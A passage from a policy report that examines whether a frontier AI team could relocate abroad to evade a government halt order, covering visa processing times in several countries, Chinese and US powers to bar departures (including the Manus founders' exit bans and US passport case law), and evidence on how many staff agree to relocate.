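| Singapore | ONE Pass: S$30,000 a month, or outstanding achievements | 4 weeks | – | No | Passes for families, and the spouse may apply to work | December 2026 |
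| Japan | Highly Skilled Professional: 70 points for education, career, salary and research | 10 days for the entry certificate | About 7 weeks on average | No | Spouse may work, and sometimes parents may come | September 2024 |
| United Kingdom | Global Talent: leaders or potential leaders in fields including AI | 3 weeks from abroad | – | No | Partner and children | August 2026 |
| Canada | Global Talent Stream: listed occupations or specialised talent | 10 business days for the employer's assessment, then 2 weeks for the permit | 8 business days for the assessment | Yes, for 15 or 30 days in qualifying jobs | Same speed if the family applies together | May–October 2026 |
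| France | Talent permit: a qualifying contract and a salary of €39,582 or €59,373, depending on the category | Usually 15 days, up to 45 | 2 to 3 weeks | No, but the visa allows work on arrival | Spouse may work | September 2025–October 2026 |

The two Gulf entries are less certain than the rest. They describe the schemes as they were in 2024 and 2025, and the five-day figure comes from an announcement about a single streamlined service in Dubai.

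Singapore's Ministry of Manpower aims to process an Employment Pass application, or at least give an update, within 10 business days if the employer is registered in Singapore. A company that is not registered there needs a local sponsor, and most of these applications take up to six weeks. After approval, the employee has six months to enter Singapore, and the ministry issues the pass immediately once they have arrived and the employer has supplied a local address and other details. An anonymous applicant in the forum thread *How long will my work pass (EP, S-Pass, WP) application take* reported being warned that the process might take three months, though this is weak evidence about the typical case.

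Well-paid researchers could use the ONE Pass. It lasts up to five years and lets holders start a company, work for several employers at once and change jobs without reapplying, according to the ministry's *Key facts on Overseas Networks & Expertise Pass*. Its *When can I apply for an Overseas Networks & Expertise Pass?* gives a processing time of four weeks for most cases. From 28 January 2027 the pass will have a track for AI and technology specialists, replacing an older scheme described in the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Tech.Pass*. KPMG (2026) notes that the new track will count stock options towards the salary test. This matters to staff of AI start-ups, who often receive much of their pay in shares.

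Japan has the widest gap between stated and reported times. A foreign professional normally needs a Certificate of Eligibility, which the employer can request from the immigration authorities, before applying for a visa. The Ministry of Justice's *FAQ on the Points-Based Preferential Immigration Control and Residency Management Treatment* (2024) gives a target of 10 days from receipt for highly skilled professionals. The target does not cover incomplete or doubtful applications, or some that claim points for research achievements, because the minister has to consult another agency about them. According to the ministry's processing statistics, *在留審査処理期間（日数）* (2026), certificates granted in June 2026 took an average of 49 days in the research category and 51 days for ordinary engineers, so the priority route was only two days faster on average.

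Other reports are closer to the official average than to the target. ACROSEED, a Japanese immigration practice, has seen several cases take a month to a month and a half, and the Embassy of Japan in Sweden's *Certificate of Eligibility* tells applicants to allow one to three months. Japan also has a simpler route for high earners that doesn't use points. According to the Embassy of Japan in Spain, it requires an income of at least 20 million yen and either a master's degree or more than 10 years' experience. Many frontier researchers would meet these requirements.

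In Britain, most applicants for a Global Talent visa first need an endorsement from an approved body that judges them to be a leader or potential leader in their field. Winners of certain prizes can skip this step. The government's *Apply for the Global Talent visa* gives three weeks for a visa decision if the applicant is abroad and eight if they are in the country, starting once they have proved their identity and supplied documents. Applicants can file for the endorsement and the visa together, but if the endorsement is refused, the visa is too, according to *Work in the UK as a leader in digital technology*. Visa holders can change jobs without telling the government.

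Visa fees would be a very small part of the budget. A single person pays £766 for the visa and usually £1,035 a year for healthcare, so a five-year stay costs about £5,900. For 50 people without families, that is roughly £300,000. By comparison, Arcee spent about $20 million in total on its Trinity family of models, including salaries.

Most Canadian employers who want to hire a foreigner need a labour market impact assessment, an official finding on how the hire would affect Canadian workers. The Global Talent Stream speeds this up for listed occupations and for specialised staff referred by an approved partner organisation. According to the Government of Canada's *Hire a top foreign talent through the Global Talent Stream*, the government aims to process the assessment within 10 days and expects to do so 80% of the time. It sets the same standard for the work permit that follows. Some jobs,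 such as certain transfers within a company, need no assessment, and many of these also qualify for two-week permit processing, according to the Government of Canada's *Global Skills Strategy for workers*. Applicants must apply from outside Canada with complete documents, and give fingerprints and a photograph within two weeks if asked.

French employers do not need a separate work permit to hire someone with a Talent card, according to the government guide, Service-Public's *Talent card*. One category covers research staff of companies that the state recognises as innovative, and another covers people transferred within an international group after at least three months' service. The guide and France-Visas' *International talents and economic attractiveness* give somewhat different salary floors, but any frontier researcher would earn well above both. Under the EU Blue Card category, the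 visa lets the employee start work on arrival, before the residence card is issued, according to Business France's *"Talent Highly qualified – European Union Blue Card" status*.

The 15 days in the table comes from France-Visas' *The visa application process*. It is a general figure for visa decisions, and the period starts only after an appointment at a consulate or visa centre. Two months without an answer legally counts as a refusal. France Immigration, an adviser to employers, reports an average of two to three weeks for the type of long-stay visa that also serves as a residence permit.

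### What a business visit allows

Staff can usually travel sooner as business visitors. For a short visit to most of these countries, US citizens need no visa or can get one quickly. Business visitors may normally attend meetings and conferences, negotiate contracts and inspect sites, but may not take a local job or do the hands-on work of a local employee, even if a foreign company pays them. A relocated team could use these visits to choose a data centre and sign the lease. Operating a training run from the host's office would normally count as work.

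Canada lets people in management jobs, or jobs that normally need a degree, work without a permit for up to 15 days once every six months or 30 days once a year. They must show a border officer the job offer, get a document marked "authorized to work", and stop working when the period ends. Gemini 2.0 Flash took 40 days to train and Arcee's Trinity Large took 33, so someone who arrived under this exemption at the start of either run would have had to stop working before it finished.

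Even people who can visit a country freely need a different status for longer stays. France, for instance, requires a long-stay visa from any adult coming for more than three months, apart from certain exempt groups such as EU citizens. People can apply no earlier than three months before leaving, according to Service-Public's *Long stay visa (stay of more than 3 months to 1 year)*.

### The raid in Georgia

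On 4 September 2025, US immigration officers raided a battery factory that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building near Savannah, Georgia. They detained 475 people, more than 300 of them South Koreans. Many worked for LG or its contractors and had come to install and test equipment. US officials said they were working illegally. Some had entered under the visa waiver programme or on B-1 business visas, which allow only limited kinds of work.

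The law was less clear than the raid made it seem. US rules let B-1 visitors install or repair equipment bought from a foreign supplier, and train Americans to use it, if the sales contract requires it. They may not do ordinary construction work. Lawyers for some of the detained workers argued that their clients had stayed within these rules. Companies had used short-term visas this way for years, partly because the United States has no work visa reserved for South Koreans, and its main visa for skilled workers, the H-1B, has an annual lottery.

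About a week later, a chartered plane took more than 300 of the Koreans home. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, expected the raid to delay the factory by at least two to three months because the company had to replace the specialists. The two governments set up a working group on visas. American officials confirmed that South Koreans could use the B-1 or the visa waiver to install, service and repair equipment for their companies' US investments, and the US embassy in Seoul set up a dedicated desk for investors. These changes mostly clarified existing rules.

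Georgia had used large subsidies to attract the factory, and President Trump said afterwards that he wanted foreign experts to train American workers. That did not protect the specialists, because the officers enforcing immigration rules were not the officials seeking the investment. A 50-person AI training team in an office is less conspicuous than a construction site, but its members are harder to replace. Detaining a handful of its specialists could stop a training run, and a removal order could keep them out of the country for years.

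### Why nationality matters

Many AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, looked at where researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference had taken their first degrees. Among leading researchers at US institutions, 38% had taken them in China and 37% in the United States, so more than six in ten had started university abroad. In official US surveys, roughly three-fifths of computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates are also foreign-born.

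These figures are several years old, and they measure education or birthplace rather than citizenship. Some people counted have since become US citizens, while some graduates of American universities are foreign nationals. No frontier developer seems to publish the citizenship of its research staff. A core team drawn from this workforce would probably include several nationalities and many people without a US passport.

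A French citizen can move to any EU country and start work at once, while a Chinese colleague would need a permit in any of the seven countries in the table. Americans in certain professions can apply for a Canadian work permit at the border under the North American trade agreement. Chinese and Indian citizens generally need a visa to enter Canada, so its 30-day exemption would be harder for them to use at short notice. Applicants may also need police certificates and other documents that depend on where they apply from, and background checks take longer for some nationalities than for others. Many of these people would not need permission to work in their own country, so the choice of host country partly decides which members of a team can arrive first.

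Foreign nationals also differ in what they lose by leaving the United States. H-1B status ends when the worker leaves the job with the sponsoring US employer, even if the visa in their passport is still valid. To return, the worker would need an employer to file a new petition. Workers already selected in the H-1B lottery can often avoid it the second time if they have not used up the six-year limit. Someone waiting for permanent residence can usually keep their place in the queue once the government has approved an immigrant petition, but would need a US job offer to use it.

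Bringing a researcher back to the United States could also have cost the employer $100,000. In September 2025 President Trump imposed that payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. The immigration service later said it did not apply to people extending or changing their status from inside. A federal judge in Washington upheld the payment in December 2025, and the US Chamber of Commerce, which had brought the case, appealed. Other lawsuits continued elsewhere. The proclamation was due to lapse on 21 September 2026 unless the president extended it, so whether employers would still owe the payment depends on him and on the courts.

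Permanent residents, unlike US citizens, can travel freely only if the United States remains their home. A green card normally stops working as an entry document after a year's absence, unless the holder obtained a re-entry permit before leaving. That permit usually lasts two years. Officials can find sooner that a person has abandoned their residence if the person appears to have moved abroad for good. An absence of more than six months can also delay citizenship.

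Visa rules can delay a job change even within one country. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a Californian maker of AI coding tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its research staff. Several other employees who were due to join Google had to wait at Windsurf for visa transfers, even though they were already in the country and Google had money, lawyers and long experience of sponsoring visas. H-1B workers can usually start a new job once the new employer has filed its petition, but other visas, such as the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability, require workers to wait for approval. A move abroad also involves a new country's rules, and the new employer may be only a few weeks old.

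### A timeline for 50 people

The 50-person team from the earlier example has eight roles of five people each and ten roles that depend on a single specialist. Suppose 20 of the team are US citizens, 15 are Chinese, five are Indian and ten are from elsewhere, including two citizens of the host state. The other 48 apply on the same day through an employer already registered there, so the team's wait depends on the slowest application.

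The fast host state has Canada's priority times. The team takes two weeks to gather documents, the employer's assessment takes two, the permit takes two, and people need a week to travel and start. The slow host state has Canada's non-priority times for everyone. The Government of Canada's *Labour Market Impact Assessment application processing times* showed an average of 64 business days, or about 13 weeks, for ordinary high-wage jobs in May 2026, compared with 8 business days for the Global Talent Stream. Permits took another five to ten weeks in December 2025, according to CIC News' *Skilled workers in these occupations can get a work permit within two weeks* (2025). The employer also has to advertise the jobs before applying, and four weeks is a reasonable guess for that and the paperwork.

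In the example, 80% of applications finish on time, which matches Canada's service standard, and most of the rest run four or five weeks late. Three people wait eight extra weeks for security checks. These delay lengths are guesses.

| Group | People | Working in the fast state by | Working in the slow state by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-state citizens | 2 | Week 1 | Week 1 |
| Applications on time | 38 | Week 7 | Week 23 |
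| Applications running late | 7 | Week 11 | Week 28 |
| Security checks | 3 | Week 15 | Week 31 |

Most of the team is at work by week 7 in the fast state, but the run may have to wait until week 15. If the three people held for checks are a random selection, there is about a 50% chance that at least one is a sole specialist. The late applications are also a problem. If each of the ten sole specialists has an 80% chance of getting a permit on time, the chance that all ten get one on time is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

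With a backup for every such role, the chance that both people for a given role are late is 4%, and the chance that all ten roles are filled on time rises to about 66%. This assumes that the delays are independent, which is optimistic. A mistake by the employer or a backlog at one consulate could delay a specialist and their backup together.

A wait of 15 weeks is less serious for a team that left without its old employer's files. Such a team would probably need six to twelve months to prepare for a full-size run, and the first arrivals could start on the software and data. A team with all its files might need only two or three months, so waiting for visas could delay its run. In the slow state, visas would delay either team, unless people still waiting could lawfully work from home.

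### What a willing host could speed up

Much of the wait depends on policy. In Canada, the same department took eight times as long to assess an ordinary high-wage job as one in its priority stream. A government that wanted the project could exempt its staff from the assessment, accept the team as a group, assign an officer to chase missing documents and let people start work while checks continued.

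Governments have made much larger exceptions in emergencies. In March 2022 the European Union gave people fleeing Ukraine the right to live and work in its member states without examining each person's asylum claim, and millions used it. Saudi Arabia has also granted citizenship by royal order to selected foreign scientists and doctors. An exception for 50 engineers would take very little administrative work by comparison, though it would be less popular than admitting refugees if the home state objected.

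Governments do not always process visas quickly, even when they intend to. Japan has promised highly skilled professionals priority treatment since 2012, but its average wait is still about five times its target. A small project would get more personal attention than thousands of ordinary applicants, but its sponsors would still have to get several agencies to cooperate. Security checks would probably be the hardest part to speed up, especially for citizens of a rival power who would have access to the project's model weights. A host that waived those checks would be putting the weights, the asset it most wanted, at risk.

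Some documents are also outside the host's control. Police certificates come from the countries where applicants have lived, and they can take weeks. Passports come from each applicant's own government, which for many of the team would be the one that wanted the project stopped.

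## Can the home government stop staff from leaving?

China can stop selected AI staff from leaving, and in 2026 it began requiring some of them to get approval before any foreign trip. The United States does not generally require people to get permission to leave. Its officials can stop individuals if they have evidence against them, but they would struggle to stop a whole profession.

### How China tightened travel for AI staff

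In early 2025 Chinese officials advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States, but did not ban them from going. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* lists data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff as the reported reasons. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their foreign travel plans, but did not necessarily need approval.

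In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had started requiring certain people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the version of the story in The Straits Times, said they included founders, researchers and executives. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and the heads of state companies, but rarely by staff at private firms. Officials chose people by their importance to the country rather than by seniority or employer. That suits a government worried about relocation, because some of a core team's essential specialists may be fairly junior.

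The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that by late September the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Officials plan to add more people over time. The rule probably makes it harder for an executive to stay abroad after an approved business trip, since the family might not be allowed to follow.

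All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg. Nobody has published the number of people affected, the criteria, or the penalty for travelling without approval.

### Order No. 841

China also has a published rule on exit bans. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued Order No. 841 on 22 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. It supplements an exit and entry law from 2013. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets officials bar Chinese citizens from leaving on these grounds:

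- Document fraud or illegal border crossing. If the person has served administrative detention for it, immigration authorities can impose a ban of six months to three years.
- Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests. A central government department or a provincial government can impose a ban of six months to three years, starting when the person returns to China.
- Breaches of export-control, technology-trade or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security. The commerce ministry and other central departments can impose a ban, and the article sets no time limit.

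The technology ground is the one that matters to AI staff. It requires both a breach and a possible danger to security, as an unnamed police-university professor stressed in *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, add that officials may not bar people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer.

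But neither condition is hard to meet. The breach only has to be one that "may" endanger security, the list of rules is open-ended, and the article does not require an earlier penalty, though it does for document fraud. Song and Guan list relocating a core team among the situations that companies should check with particular care.

The department that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to challenge it. It can skip this if notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation, which would be easy to claim in a case about advanced AI. Song and Guan think the notice has to come before the ban, but the article does not specify the order. The National Law Review (2026), in an alert written for companies, warns that employees may get no advance notice. The same alert found no implementing rules.

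Other articles would help officials notice a group preparing to leave. Officials can demand documents and electronic data to check an applicant's reasons for travelling. Anyone who writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy, and agencies that help people with visas and other travel paperwork must register with the immigration authorities.

China's National Immigration Administration told Global Times that the order would not interfere with tourism, family visits, study or business trips. The internet regulator said the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). It is plausible that most travellers will be unaffected, since the order creates no general exit permit. But these statements cover only the published order, and the approvals Bloomberg described appear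 to be a separate system.

The bans in Article 4 apply only to Chinese citizens, but Article 3 lets officials refuse exit to travellers of any nationality who give them false documents or statements. The 2013 law already lets officials stop foreigners from leaving China if they are criminal suspects or if another law or regulation forbids them to leave. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, thinks this power could apply to a foreigner who breaks China's export rules.

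### What happened to Manus

In March 2026 the Chinese authorities barred two founders of the start-up Manus from leaving China, though both had already moved abroad. Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks for users with little supervision. It builds on other companies' models, so it had no frontier training run to move.

Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022 and launched the agent in March 2025. That July it moved its headquarters to Singapore. KrASIA reported that the company had closed most of its Chinese operations and laid off dozens of people, while the parent company remained in China. Chinese press reports at the time said that it had about 120 staff in China and would move just over 40 core technical people. The company did not publicly explain its reasons. Press reports mentioned Chinese regulation and geopolitical risk, and a base in Singapore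 also made it easier to buy advanced chips and deal with American investors.

The move looked complete when Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it had bought Manus for about $2 billion. China's National Security Commission, which Xi Jinping leads, called the deal a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out the country's technology base, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Beijing brands Meta's Manus acquisition as "conspiratorial"*. Several Chinese agencies began reviewing the deal under export-control, investment and competition law.

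In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials there questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within China. A day after the news broke, a foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

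On 27 April the Commission announced that the state had prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. By early June Meta had cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems, according to *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (The Business Times, 2026). The founders were trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback. Investors including Tencent and HSG eventually bought Meta's shares, according to a person close to the deal quoted in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*).

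Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* reported that regulators had told Manus it could operate undisturbed once the separation was complete. Manus became independent again on 1 September. Realtid's *Efter stoppad Meta-affär* reported that both founders attended a product launch in Singapore that month, and a source told Lianhe Zaobao that their exit bans had ended. The bans had lasted roughly six months.

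In October Manus raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Press reports valued the company at about $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. Its overseas headquarters are still in Singapore, but its capital is now mostly Chinese, and all 17 jobs it advertised that day were in Beijing. Xiao has since set up another software company in Beijing, which he owns outright, according to UDN's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司 全資持股主營AI軟體* (2026).

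By January 2026, the company's headquarters, core technical staff and new owner were all outside China. Beijing could still undo the sale because the parent company had stayed in China and the founders were Chinese citizens who came when officials called them. If the founders had stayed in Singapore, the exit ban would have been useless, although they might have been unable to visit China safely for years. The case predates Order No. 841. The 2013 law already allowed exit bans, but CISTEC thinks the new order gives a clearer legal basis for one like this.

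The Manus case is better evidence about foreign ownership than about relocation. Beijing took no known action against the company in the five months between the move and the sale. Stefanie Kam, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Lianhe Zaobao that Beijing had objected to the American buyer, not to Manus's business. A developer that trained its own frontier models would probably have attracted attention sooner. Now that travel approvals have begun, some of the 40 or so people who moved in 2025 might need permission to make the same move today.

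### Passports in the United States

American citizens do not need permission to leave the country, but federal law generally requires them to carry a valid US passport when they do. The State Department can refuse or revoke a passport, and it once did so freely.

In early 1952 the chemist Linus Pauling applied for a passport to attend a scientific meeting in London on protein structure. Ruth Shipley, who ran the State Department's passport division, refused because the trip would not be in the country's best interests. Officials suspected Pauling of Communist sympathies, though he denied ever having joined the party. He missed the meeting, but his colleague Robert Corey went. After scientists protested, the department gave Pauling a limited passport that summer. The government had delayed his travel by a few months without a charge or a court hearing. Corey's attendance limited the harm,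 but an AI team with only one specialist in an area would have nobody to take that person's place.

The Supreme Court later limited this power in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958). The department had refused passports to the artist Rockwell Kent and a psychiatrist because they would not sign statements about Communist Party membership. By five votes to four, the justices held that the right to travel is part of the liberty protected by the Fifth Amendment, and that Congress had not authorised refusals on such grounds. They did not decide whether Congress could authorise them.

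*Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964) concerned a restriction that Congress had enacted, which made it a crime for members of registered Communist organisations to apply for or use a passport. The Supreme Court struck it down because it covered every member, regardless of what they knew or intended or where they wanted to go.

In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the State Department could revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany. Agee had announced a campaign to expose CIA officers abroad and had begun carrying it out. The department acted under a regulation covering people whose activities abroad cause, or are likely to cause, serious damage to national security or foreign policy. The Court found that Congress had implicitly accepted the government's long-standing view of its power to revoke passports on these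 grounds, and it allowed the government to offer a hearing after the revocation instead of before. The regulation is still in force.

The government cannot use passports to stop travel to most countries either. Since 1978 the law has allowed it to restrict travel only to places that are at war with the United States, have armed hostilities, or pose an imminent danger to travellers' health or safety. It has used this power to restrict travel to North Korea, but Switzerland, Canada and Singapore would not qualify.

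Revoking a passport does little to bring back someone who has already left. The US State Department revoked Edward Snowden's passport in June 2013, but he flew from Hong Kong to Moscow and has lived in Russia ever since.

Woodruff expects a president to use the emergency-powers law against a departing company. The law lets the president block funds and transactions, but Congress has excluded transactions ordinarily incident to travel, including living expenses and travel arrangements. A president could use it to freeze the company's money but would need another legal basis to stop its engineers from leaving the country.

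### Staff who are not US citizens

The State Department cannot revoke a foreign passport. In the example of a 50-person team, 30 members are not US citizens, so they could still leave even if officials revoked every American passport on the team.

The US government has a separate power to stop foreigners from leaving. The immigration statute lets the president set rules for their departure, and regulations from the Cold War allow officials to block departures that would harm US interests. These include departures by foreigners whose technical or scientific training an enemy or potential enemy might use against the American military or its allies. Anyone stopped can ask for a hearing.

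Officials used this power against Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. He lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist links and decided to return to China. The government seized his papers, detained him for about two weeks, and then kept him in the Los Angeles area for five years, even though immigration officials had ordered his deportation. He left in 1955 under a diplomatic bargain with Beijing and went on to lead China's missile programme. Holding him delayed that work but gave him little reason to stay once he could leave.

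The regulation fits best when a team is moving to a rival power. A government that invoked it against an Indian engineer moving to Canada would have to argue that Canada was a potential enemy, or that the knowledge would probably reach one. Judges would also ask whether training a commercial AI model was close enough to military work, though the military's growing use of AI makes that connection easier to argue.

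### Arrests and court orders

American officials more often stop people through the criminal courts. In July 2018 FBI agents arrested Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer who had worked on Apple's self-driving car project, at San Jose airport as he was about to fly to China. He had told Apple he planned to join a Chinese carmaker, and the company had found he had downloaded confidential files. He pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2022.

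After an arrest, a judge can require the defendant to hand over a passport, stay in the district or wear a tracking device until trial. Prosecutors can also ask a judge to hold a witness whose testimony is essential and who might not answer a subpoena. A magistrate can approve an arrest warrant within hours, but only with evidence about the person named in it.

Such evidence would be hard to find against an engineer who took no files. Under the federal trade-secrets law of 2016, a civil judge cannot bar someone from a job merely because of what they know. If Congress backed a halt order by making it a crime for Americans to continue the work abroad, prosecutors could charge a group with conspiracy before anyone left, using messages about the plan as evidence. Whether US law can reach the work itself once they are abroad is a separate question.

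Some staff may hold US security clearances, which require them to report personal foreign trips in advance and can be revoked if they don't. This rule is the closest American equivalent to the approvals now required of some Chinese AI staff, but it applies only to people who accepted it, and losing a clearance does not stop anyone from leaving.

### Could Washington hold back a class of engineers?

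Suppose the government has ordered a halt, and the State Department revokes the passport of every citizen who worked on a frontier run in the past two years. The government would rely on *Agee*, arguing that these people's activities abroad would probably cause serious damage to national security.

The engineers would have good replies. Agee had declared his plans and acted on them, while most of the engineers would have done neither. The regulation covers an individual's activities, which the department would be inferring from a job history. No administration has a settled practice of refusing passports because of what people know, and the decision in *Kent* depended on the absence of such a practice. The engineers could also cite *Aptheker*, since the order would cover people who wanted a holiday in Mexico as well as those planning to restart training in Zurich.

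The government could still win in court. Lower courts have accepted limits on foreign travel more readily than limits on travel between states. In 2021, for instance, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal of passports to people with large unpaid tax debts. Judges also tend to defer to presidents on national security, and they might be especially reluctant to block an order that followed a serious AI accident.

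An order covering the whole profession would probably fail, at least for citizens. An order aimed at a dozen named people would have a much better chance if officials had evidence that each planned to join the relocated project. Congress could improve the odds of a broader order by explicitly authorising it, limiting it to certain destinations and a few months, and giving each person a prompt hearing.

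How quickly judges would act varies a great deal in past cases:

- When President Trump barred travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries in January 2017, a judge blocked part of the order the next day, and another suspended most of it nationwide within a week.
- When he changed the rules on sex markers in passports in January 2025, challengers sued on 7 February and won a first injunction on 18 April. The Supreme Court let the policy take effect again in November.
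- A group of Americans on the government's No Fly List, which covers suspected terrorists, sued in June 2010. They waited until June 2014 for a ruling that the process for challenging a listing was inadequate.

The engineers' case would be more like the first two, because they could point to a public order affecting many people at once. A court would probably issue a temporary ruling within days or weeks. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, however, judges can usually protect only the people who sue or a certified class. The case could take much longer if the government claimed that its reasons were secret.

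Even a few weeks' delay might give the government enough time to secure the company's weights and chips, question staff and look for grounds to arrest the organisers. But the delay would barely affect a team that had to rebuild its software and data anyway.

### China and the United States compared

The times in this table are estimates based on the cases above, except for the length of the Manus bans.

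| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Permission needed to leave | For selected AI staff and some of their relatives | None |
| Main legal basis | The 2013 law and Order No. 841; none published for the travel approvals | Passport rules, departure rules for foreigners, and criminal law |
| Time to stop one person | The same day, if the person is in China | Hours to days, with evidence |
| Time to stop a team of 50 | Days, or no time at all for people who already need approval | Days to issue an order, then a court challenge within days or weeks |
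| Likely length | Open-ended; about six months for the Manus founders | Until a judge lifts the order or the criminal case ends |

China's main advantage is that it can identify people before they try to leave. The American government has no public list of the engineers who matter most to a frontier run, so it would have to get the names from the developers, which might be the companies trying to leave. But Chinese officials can hold only people who are in the country. Chinese researchers who already work in Singapore, London or California can ignore an exit ban while they stay abroad, although they may have relatives in China.

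Either government would make recruitment somewhat harder by restricting departures. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that China's rules may push ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to need approval. Nobody has measured this yet. Xiao said Manus received more than a thousand applications in one day after its September launch, which suggests that at least one company whose founders had been barred from leaving could still attract staff. But he had a reason to advertise its popularity, and people applying for jobs in Beijing are not the ones most likely to be put off by the rules.

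Restricting departures would probably hurt the United States more than China, because the United States depends on researchers from abroad. Many of them could work elsewhere, and a visible attempt to stop some of them from leaving would give students and engineers who had not yet arrived a reason to choose Canada or Britain. China recruits mostly its own citizens, who have fewer ways to avoid the rules and often have family ties that bring them home.

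## How many staff would agree to go?

Even if the home state lets researchers leave, a relocated project needs them to be willing to go. No frontier developer has asked its researchers to emigrate after a halt order, so estimates have to come from other relocations. When two parts of the US government moved staff out of Washington, 37% and 23% of those affected agreed to go. Companies leaving Russia relocated between about 5% and more than half of their staff, but some did not ask everyone.

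### Two agency moves out of Washington

In June 2019 the US Agriculture Department said it would move most of two research agencies to the Kansas City area. They were the Economic Research Service, which mainly employs economists, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which awards research grants. Staff had about a month to answer and could change their minds until the end of September. WGBH (2019) reported that by the July deadline 72 of 171 people at the first agency and 73 of 224 at the second had accepted, or just under 37% overall. The rest had declined or not replied.

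The department told staff in letters that it would remove anyone who declined to move, according to the Portland Press Herald (2019). The head of a Kansas City development council called the result "very strong for any HQ relocation", though his council had lobbied for the move. Employees of the Economic Research Service had expected worse, predicting that up to 75% would leave, Agri-Pulse reported. The department had not surveyed them before deciding.

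*Agency Relocations* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that both agencies lost over half of their staff. The number of economists at the Economic Research Service fell from 165 to 131 in a year. Officials said the loss of managers slowed the recovery because too few remained to make hiring decisions. Staffing and output had largely recovered by September 2021, after about two years, but most employees were new and had less experience. A relocated AI team could rebuild in the same way, but it would lose much of the advantage of having moved.

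The Bureau of Land Management, which looks after federal land, did worse. In July 2019 it announced that it would move its headquarters to Grand Junction, Colorado, and other jobs to offices across the western states. The Durango Herald reported that the plan covered 328 positions, but many were vacant and some were already in the West. Only 176 people had to move, and 41 of them (23%) accepted. The rest declined or left before they received a notice, according to Federal News Network's *Vacancies persist after BLM relocation drove experienced, diverse employees from agency*.

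An earlier count reported by The Wildlife Society looked much better, with 90 of 179 staff accepting. The two counts probably include different people, but some of those who accepted may also have changed their minds.

Vacancies at headquarters rose by 169%. Staff told auditors that losing key decision makers delayed guidance and policy, according to GAO's *Bureau of Land Management* (2021). In September 2021, under a new president, the government announced that the headquarters would return to Washington. Anyone who had sold a house to move to Colorado did so for a policy that lasted about two years. AI staff would have the same worry about moving because of a halt order, since a later government might lift it.

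### Engineers who left Russia

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, had much of its research staff in Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It stopped its work in Russia and offered to move people. JetBrains (2022) said that by December it had moved the majority and parted with those who could not relocate for personal reasons. Finding places for "well over 800 people with their families" took about nine months, even though the company already had offices in Amsterdam, Munich and Berlin. It also opened offices in Cyprus, Serbia and Armenia. JetBrains did not say how many people it had started with, so outsiders cannot calculate the acceptance rate.

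Yandex, Russia's biggest search company, stayed open in Russia, but more than 10% of its 19,000 staff had left by August 2022, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2022). When the company split in 2024, its founder, Arkady Volozh, kept four businesses outside Russia under the name Nebius. The Bell reported that more than 1,000 former Yandex employees who had left Russia joined him. They were about 5% of the pre-war headcount of 21,000, but most of the other 20,000 could keep their jobs in Russia and may never have had an offer. The 400 engineers who went to the cloud-computing business were enough to start a company that rents computing power to AI developers.

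Russian developers in general moved less than JetBrains staff. By November 2022, 11.1% of those who had been in Russia in 2021 listed a new country on their public profiles, compared with 2.8% of developers in similar countries nearby. Those who left had been more active and better connected than those who stayed, so the headcount understates what Russia lost. A headcount could also understate an AI developer's loss if its best-known researchers found it easiest to leave.

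Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Code running out* (2023) quotes Ivan Begtin, a Russian data specialist, as saying that highly qualified developers he knew had left at once. Others stayed because they had elderly parents, property or businesses. AI researchers in San Francisco have the same ties, and they would be leaving a country at peace.

### Engineers moving out of China

In May 2024 Microsoft offered some of its China-based staff transfers to countries including the United States, Ireland and Australia. The South China Morning Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the offer went to 700 to 800 people, mostly working on machine learning. Semafor's *Microsoft’s offer to relocate China workers could hit Beijing’s AI ambitions* says most were Chinese engineers working on cloud computing.

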